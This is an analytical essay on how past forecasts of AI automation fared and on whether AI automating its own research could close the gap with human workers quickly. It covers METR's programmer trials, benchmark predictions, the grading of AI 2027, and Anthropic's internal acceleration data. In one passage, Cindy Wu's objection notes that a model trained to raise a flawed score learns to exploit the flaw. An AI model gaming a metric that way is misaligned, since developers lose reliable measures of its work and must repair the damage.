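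In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Together with machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations, then trained an algorithm to extend those judgments to 702. The algorithm used O\*NET ratings for handling objects in awkward places, creative work and dealing with people, which they thought would be hard to automate. They classed an occupation as high risk if the algorithm gave it a probability of automation above 70%.

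In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid Frey and Osborne's estimate for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and got 9%. They started from the same figures but added a survey in which individual workers described what they did. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet only 24% of the clerks in the survey did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Including tasks that aren't clear from job titles cut the estimate by four-fifths, as we would expect from the fourth premise.

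Both numbers estimate what machines could technically do, not how many jobs would be lost, and Frey and Osborne's two-decade window doesn't end until 2033. But US payroll employment rose from about 137 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. The number of accountants and auditors, whose work Frey and Osborne gave a 94% chance of being automatable, grew from about 1.3 million in 2012 to about 1.6 million in 2024.

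Frey and Osborne also seem to have misjudged which jobs would go first, with an estimate that was too high for accountants and probably too low for writers. They gave writers and software developers about a 4% probability of being automated, because they expected creative work to resist automation. Demand for freelance writing has since fallen sharply, and young people's employment has fallen in some occupations, including software development.

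At a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed. In 2025 US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, and average pay was about $520,000, according to Deena Mousa's 2025 article in the magazine *Works in Progress*.

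AI did enter the field. By 2025 US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. Mousa gives several reasons why they have not replaced the doctors:

- Most tools look for one kind of finding, such as a stroke, and many do worse on scans from hospitals that did not supply their training data.
- Reading images takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time.
- Regulators and insurers are reluctant to let software issue a diagnosis without a doctor.
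- Hospitals order more scans when reading them gets faster.

The first two are abilities the software lacks, of the kind the first premise describes. The last two would hold even if the software were perfect. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that his 2016 remark was too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The remark was bad career advice, since students who followed it missed one of the best job markets in medicine.

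Forecasts about driverless cars have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. By 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. Industry forecasts were then far too optimistic. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

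Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. By early 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. That was less than 0.2% of the roughly 250 million weekly trips, including deliveries, that Uber handled in mid-2025. Brin's forecast was only about three years too early for a first public service, but most people still can't use one.

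Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, drew a lesson from self-driving cars in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate published by Habryka. Five to ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving, except in rare or adversarial situations. Handling those took much larger vision systems and a lot of work on the cars themselves. Cotra suspected that some AI forecasters were making the same mistake by concluding that something is only a few years away because they can see how it could be done.

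### Speeding up programmers

The cleanest test of a forecast about AI at work is a trial by METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon measurements. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) collected predictions before measuring the result.

Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025. The programmers recorded their screens and earned $150 an hour.

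| Who | When | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | Before the results | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | Before the results | 38% less |
| The programmers | Before each task | 24% less |
| The programmers | After the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | | 19% more |

The economists' forecasts implied that a job taking an hour without AI would take 37 minutes with it. It actually took about 71 minutes. The experts had detailed information about the projects and the study design, and they could earn $50 or more for an accurate answer. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was about how much AI would help.

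Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five of them. The programmers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and complicated, with more than a million lines of code on average. The AI was also unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. It also didn't use the unwritten knowledge they had built up over the years. Reliability and tacit knowledge are two of the requirements that reasoning ability doesn't supply, and 88 experts who were paid to be accurate mostly overlooked how much they would matter here.

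The result covers 16 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to unfamiliar code or small new projects, where AI might help a lot. They also thought better models could soon change it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten who had been in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), while the 47 new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero.

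These figures probably understate the gain, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed programmers up materially, unlike those of early 2025.

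The experts therefore got even the direction of the effect in early 2025 wrong, but their main error may have been timing. A year later, the measured gain for the returning programmers was about half what the experts had predicted, and the true gain was probably larger.

More recent evidence is weaker. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two figures differ because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before, such as building a nonessential dashboard. For March 2025, the median respondent claimed a gain of 1.3 times, although METR's trial had measured a slowdown in that period. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that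 both had exaggerated.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a model that METR assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6, a model less than a year old, achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures how fast the tools are improving, not how much they help.

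### What AI would be able to do

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, especially in mathematics. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, but the best model had already reached 50% in June 2022. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes Eli Lifland, who admitted that July that he had "badly underestimated progress" on both. Lifland moved his median date for human-level AI from 2060 to 2050.

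In late 2021, the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished math problems ranging up to research level. The best models then solved less than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest problems, expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years. Six weeks after the benchmark was introduced, OpenAI announced that an early version of its o3 model had scored 25%. The version it later released scored about 10% in Epoch's test, five times the previous best. Models have since solved nearly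 all of the problems.

Forecasters who expected fast progress have also underestimated how soon AI would gain some abilities. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI to match experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Meta's Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* still describes the essay as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that METR's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within a couple of months withdrew the prediction as too cautious. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about a working week.

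Coding is an exception. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best model scored 74.5%, only slightly above the starting score of 72%. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Both sets of forecasters were extrapolating from a year of very fast progress.

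### *AI 2027* checked against events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it contains dozens of numbers, while most forecasts contain one. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measures in the scenario had moved, on average, at about 65% of the predicted speed. With more data they raised this to about 75% in July, and in August AI Futures Project (2026) put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included. This is a modest error for a scenario that many readers found wild, though the forecasters graded their own work.

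Progress was faster than forecast on some measures and slower on others. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Forecasters in the separate survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after an AI company reached that valuation in the scenario. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the team had overestimated how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

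*AI 2027* allowed for missing abilities. It predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and that computer-using assistants would struggle to attract many users. Lifland and Kokotajlo count the second prediction as correct, and ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, did struggle to attract users. The fourth premise doesn't describe these forecasters well, because they knew reliability was a problem and expected developers to fix it within about two years.

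Critics have also misread the title of *AI 2027* as the team's median forecast. The team presented 2027 as one of the most likely single years. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that by publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

### Three forecasters since 2023

In the November 2023 debate, Habryka asked Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Their median answers were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively. Kokotajlo and Erdil have since published new dates, but for different questions.

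| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | End of 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | A company would give up its programmers before its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI research is fully automated | 2027 |
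| Cotra | November 2023 | AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 2036 |
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 2063 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

Erdil's date has moved 23 years closer in three years. The most recent question may be the hardest, because full automation could include physical work. The date for remote jobs alone has therefore probably moved further. In 2023 Erdil thought there was an even chance that Cotra's approach, which forecasts AI from the computing power available to train it, captured most of what mattered. If it did, Erdil's dates would have been close to Cotra's. The 40 years came mostly from the possibility that it did not, in which case Erdil expected unforeseen obstacles and saw no clear alternative route. In Patel's November 2026 debate,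 Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance of runaway progress in AI software within three years.

Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's history of them starts with a median of about 2070 in 2018, inferred from a probability he gave on a forecasting site. The median fell to 2050 in early 2020, to 2030 that November, and to 2027 at the end of 2022, then moved later, reaching the end of 2030 by January 2026. Some of the delay came a year earlier, from a closer look at the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing a programmer's job. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had.

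The forecast dates then moved earlier again, because coding agents improved faster than the team expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the team concluded from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was already making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, their model had given this less than a 4% chance even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team. Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz also expects fast progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

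Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast was for late 2027. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, so by their estimates the forecast is about as likely as not to come true. That looks optimistic, since AI still fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November test. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index has been rising fast enough that the forecast could still prove right.

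Cotra's forecasts seem to have been too late for human-level AI and too early for useful products. Cotra's 2020 method put human-level AI in about 2053. Tom Davidson's 2023 update, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, moved that to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even 2043 now feels late. Yet Cotra told Habryka that the useful products expected in 2021 had only arrived in 2023. Kokotajlo also admitted to expecting useful products too early, having assumed that at least one AI company would take the fastest route and do it well. In Kokotajlo's view, the tedious work of making things usable had held products back, and AI could eventually do much of that work.

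### Which way the errors go

| Prediction | Date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in traffic is very hard to program (Levy and Murnane) | 2004 | Google's cars drove on public roads by 2010 | Too slow |
| 47% of US employment at high risk (Frey and Osborne) | 2013 | Employment has grown; period ends by 2033 | Open; too fast so far |
| AI will outdo radiologists in five to ten years, so stop training them (Hinton) | 2016 | Record number of training places in 2025 | Too fast |
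| A million robotaxis in 2020 (Musk) | 2019 | None; Waymo had a small service | Too fast |
| 13% on MATH by mid-2022 | 2021 | 50% | Too slow |
| 8% or at least 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 (Christiano, Yudkowsky) | 2021 | Gold in 2025 | Too slow, if one case counts |
| Expert-level Diplomacy in 2025 (Kokotajlo) | 2021 | Roughly achieved in 2022 | Too slow |
| 99% of remote jobs replaceable in four years (Kokotajlo) | 2023 | Due in late 2027 | Open |
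| FrontierMath will resist AI for years (Tao) | 2024 | 25% within six weeks | Too slow |
| AI will cut experienced programmers' time by almost 40% | 2025 | 19% more time | Too fast |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year by end of 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Time horizon of 24 hours by end of 2026 (Cotra) | 2026 | About a working week | Too slow |

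Six of the seven forecasts about AI's abilities underestimated how quickly they would improve, and one overestimated it. All three settled forecasts about AI replacing people or speeding them up overestimated how quickly this would happen. The revenue forecast doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Revenue measures how much people pay for AI rather than what it can do, yet forecasters underestimated it too. Customers seem to have found more uses for unfinished abilities than expected, even though those abilities replaced few people.

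This is a small and uneven sample. People remember spectacular mistakes, so the list leaves out many unremarkable forecasts that were roughly right, including most of the 2025 benchmark predictions that Epoch AI studied. The forecasts about replacing workers also come largely from people with something to sell or a field to promote, and Hinton and Musk were not careful forecasters of employment. A single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong. An event given an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, and Yudkowsky's 16% did not rule out success. The evidence on MATH is stronger because the forecasters gave a range of scores and the result was far outside it.

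The three replacement and speed-up forecasts also failed for different reasons. Musk overestimated the technology. Hinton underestimated how much of a radiologist's job went beyond reading images and how much demand for scans would grow. The experts in METR's trial overestimated how much a 2025 model could add to what a programmer with five years on a project already knew. Only the last two clearly fit the claim that forecasters overlook what jobs need beyond ability at the central task, and in METR's case the error may have lasted about a year.

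Another prediction is due within months. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Among other things, such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That no longer sounds far-fetched in mathematics, but nobody has yet shown an AI system doing it in most other fields.

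## Whether automating AI research would close the gap quickly

If developers had to supply long-horizon agency, learning on the job and professional judgment separately for every occupation, full automation would probably take decades. In November 2026 Patel argued that developers may be able to skip most of this work. AI would only have to become good at AI research, because it could then design successors that learn as people do, and those could learn the other jobs. This is the strongest reply to the claim that missing abilities will delay automation, which Patel had defended for about 18 months.

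Patel's view of current AI systems has hardly changed. Answering critics 11 days later, Patel said AI is still worse than people "at almost everything." Patel estimates that IT makes up about 1% of the economy and that well-scoped coding is a small part of IT, so even superhuman programming would cover little of the work people do.

### From checkable problems to general ability

Patel's argument has four steps:

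1. AI improves fastest at work whose results someone can check.
2. Much of AI research is work of this kind.
3. Once AI does the research, a single year could bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.
4. By 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, AI would therefore be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

The evidence about checkable work comes from mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later a language model settled a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is still very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities.

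Patel also thinks the ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a proof is valuable largely for the ideas it brings. AI companies want training methods that work, and they can measure whether one does. Trying thousands of small variations would therefore be a useful way to improve a model, though a poor way to do mathematics.

Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many researchers had already identified its central idea, attention, as a good way to pass information along a long text. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A persistent AI that knew all the neighbouring fields might make such connections quickly. But the route to an invention is easier to trace after it has worked. Researchers in 2015 had many other promising ideas, and each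 took time and computing to test.

The least obvious step is getting from an AI that is good at research to one that is good at everything. Patel argues that methods of learning carry over to new subjects even when trained skills don't. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the same point with games. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, the program that trains the networks, mastered both games. If AI researchers found a method that let models learn from a few corrections, nobody would need to train them on every laboratory's slides in advance.

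GPT-6 is a reason to doubt that automating AI research would close the gap quickly. Patel says it does basically everything far better than GPT-3, yet he calls it a narrow intelligence. Six years of progress did not produce a system that learns like an employee, so another six years' worth will do so only if the new research goes into the missing abilities. Kokotajlo expects it to, and in Patel's debate he predicted that weaknesses such as needing too much data would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI did the research.

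### What METR found inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

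A well-specified task, which Patel calls well-scoped, has a clear goal and a result that someone can check, such as making a program run faster without breaking its tests. Cutting an interview so that viewers stay interested is not well specified. METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and most of its tests have clear goals. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The result depends on how METR analyses the scores:

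| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

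METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. With an overall speed-up of 1.9 times, that implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone, the figure Lifland and colleagues used when they moved their forecasts earlier. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this.

Progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. One good idea, or a shift of effort into reinforcement learning, can therefore produce an acceleration about as large as the one at Anthropic. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

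### What it means for Claude to lead research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a second kind of evidence. It reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated AI's role in its internal AI research and development on an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (AI works with no human involvement). At level 4, "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

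No category reached level 5, so Anthropic has not fully automated any of the research work it measured, and a person still supervises the work Claude leads. The share of work Claude leads can also rise quickly without a large change in ability. Claude already collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, so a modest improvement could move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once.

Claude also rated its own role, and a model might overlook what people contributed to a research task. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge made a similar error, accepting more than twice as much work from newer models as people did. But an error of that size would still leave a large increase since February.

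Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude could lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his calculation. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. The calculation assumes that tasks will keep moving up the scale at the same rate. But the tasks Claude leads so far are probably the easiest to hand over, and nobody has yet seen how long the move from level 4 to level 5 takes.

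### Whether experiments would hold it back

Patel's forecast needs a much larger acceleration than METR measured. The Epoch index allows a rough comparison. Count the pace before April 2024 as 1, and assume that OpenAI sped up as much as Anthropic did:

| Period | Years | Pace | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (mid-2020) to April 2024 | 3.8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| April 2024 to October 2025 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
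| October 2025 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The total is about 10, and the present pace would deliver 3.6 in a year. Reaching that total in one year would therefore take progress almost three times as fast as now. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, progress would have to be more than three times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why each further acceleration is hard to get:

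1. AI progress comes from more training computing and from better methods. AI researchers speed up the methods, so doubling overall progress means improving the methods perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing doesn't speed up, the work has to grow by the square of the acceleration. Cotra's rounded estimate is four to nine times as much.
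3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers need ever more help to keep the same pace. By now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are weak evidence, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that working five times as fast would be enough to double the rate of progress. Anthropic had said that doubling would take about ten times the fourfold gain it then observed, or roughly 40 times. Much of this disagreement is about how much the computing power available for experiments limits research.

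Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is also sceptical for this reason. In Patel's debate, Erdil described the disputed idea as a feedback loop in which better AI uses a fixed pool of computing and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data ever more efficiently. The loop would run long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to expect this. According to Patel's summary, Erdil gives AI about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

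The elasticity of substitution, σ, helps show what they disagree about. If researchers' work and experiments are equally important inputs to better methods, and AI supplies unlimited work while computing for experiments grows only as before, discovery speeds up by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| σ between work and experiments | Maximum speed-up from unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times |
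| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 0.75 | 8 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | No limit |

If METR is right about AI's share of the acceleration, AI has already at least doubled the speed at which researchers discover methods, so σ must be above 0.5. Experiments would then limit AI research less than bottleneck tasks seem to limit the whole economy, where σ is about 0.3, which weakens the strictest version of Erdil's objection. But to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a year, methods would have to improve seven to nine times as fast as in 2024 and 2025, which would require a σ of about 0.75 or more. METR's figures don't show that σ is that high.

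Even Forethought, which argues that limited data will not stop the feedback loop, thinks limited computing power plausibly could. Some new methods only help in larger training runs, and the supply of chips grows more slowly than software improves. AI might partly overcome these limits by designing smaller, more informative experiments.

### Research tasks without a score

Another objection is that AI research is harder to check than Patel claims. Cindy Wu argued on X, in response to the essay, that improving a measure is the easy part and that most of the work is defining one. A model trained to raise a flawed score learns to exploit the flaw, and developers have to fix the damage later.

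Patel answered with measures that should stay meaningful as methods change. Companies already use one of them, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The others are how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. The prediction score is fast and precise, but a model can predict text well and still do a job badly. The relativity test is closer to what people mean by intelligence, but if every system fails it, researchers can't use it to see whether a small change helped.

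Patel also tested whether improving training data takes expertise that AI researchers lack. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared the data and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mostly through filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without knowing other fields. This supports Patel, but only for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later stages still depend on examples that outside experts write.

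Researchers also do work that nobody scores, such as deciding which experiments to run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes this from carrying out an experiment. Claude is already superhuman at carrying out one narrow kind of experiment, which is making the code that trains a small model run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But Anthropic still found large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and METR's assessment likewise found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

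Anthropic has two results that suggest the gap is narrowing:

- Claude agents worked on an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.
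- Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Since every case was one in which the person had chosen badly, the figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than researchers in general.

A researcher's job has many of the same requirements as an editor's. GPT-6 Astra's faulty token limit in Epoch AI's pilot was a mistake in AI research.

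But AI's lack of judgment may slow AI research less than it slows other work. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI did 95% of the research and staff moved entirely to the other 5%, that 5% would get 20 times as much human attention. Research could then go up to 20 times as fast, even if only people could do their part, provided computing kept pace. Anthropic expects human review to become the next limit, as Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

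### From AI research to every other job

Erdil's concern about real-world data applies even if AI research speeds up enormously, because training a system to do AI research teaches it little about running a hotel. Forethought divides the path to automation into three phases and finds a different data problem in each.

A shortage of examples of good research judgment could significantly delay AI in matching human researchers. Once AI does the research, it will run out of human work to imitate. Companies now improve their training data largely by collecting what experts already know, and AI that surpasses the experts would have to create better examples itself. It would also invent techniques that no textbook or blog post explains, and today's models need many explanations to learn a technique well. Forethought expects these problems to slow the feedback loop, but would be surprised if they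 more than doubled the time it takes.

In the last phase, AI learns all the other jobs. Forethought assumes that by then AI will learn from as few examples as a person does. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Skills specific to one position would take longer, since AI would have to follow the one person who has them, as an apprentice does.

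This reply works only if AI gets much better at learning from few examples. The agent in FINCOSMOS needed dozens of practice sessions to master a typical finance task. Forethought notes that humans show such learning is possible, and lists several ways to reach it, including better use of what a model reads during a task and training on simulated work. It is unsure whether training a model from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning, but only one of the routes has to work for the argument to succeed.

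### When AI could do every job, and how long replacement would take

Forecasts of when AI will gain an ability are different from forecasts of when it will replace workers. Mowshowitz separates the time until someone builds a system with a given ability from the time until that system affects the physical world. He also distinguishes an AI that can take over AI research from one that could do all white-collar work. Patel's 2030 and Kokotajlo's 2027 are dates for abilities, which a few companies could reach by themselves, whereas replacing workers takes decisions by millions of employers.

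Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion in AI research. If that year began at Patel's date of 2030, it would end in 2031. Forethought thinks the main obstacle is that firms may refuse to share the data AI needs, because the data give them an advantage over rivals. It suggests that AI companies could pay a firm more than it expects to earn from its secrets, or train a model that only that firm may use. Employees may also resist training their replacements. But once one firm in an industry had cut its costs with AI, the others would find it hard not to follow.

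That pressure is weaker outside competitive industries. A public school or a tax office doesn't lose customers to a cheaper rival, and a licensed profession can keep competitors out by law. Even with an AI that learned like a person, employers would face the same questions of permission and liability as they do with today's agents.

Companies and governments can also delay the first date by deliberately slowing down, a possibility that Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 excludes. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR was then a month into its work at the company, where it measured acceleration.

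Automating physical work would take even longer. Roughly 100 million US workers can't do their jobs from home, and replacing a tenth of them with one robot each would take ten million robots. Better AI could speed up the design of the robots and their factories, but people would still have to build the first factories and connect them to the power grid.
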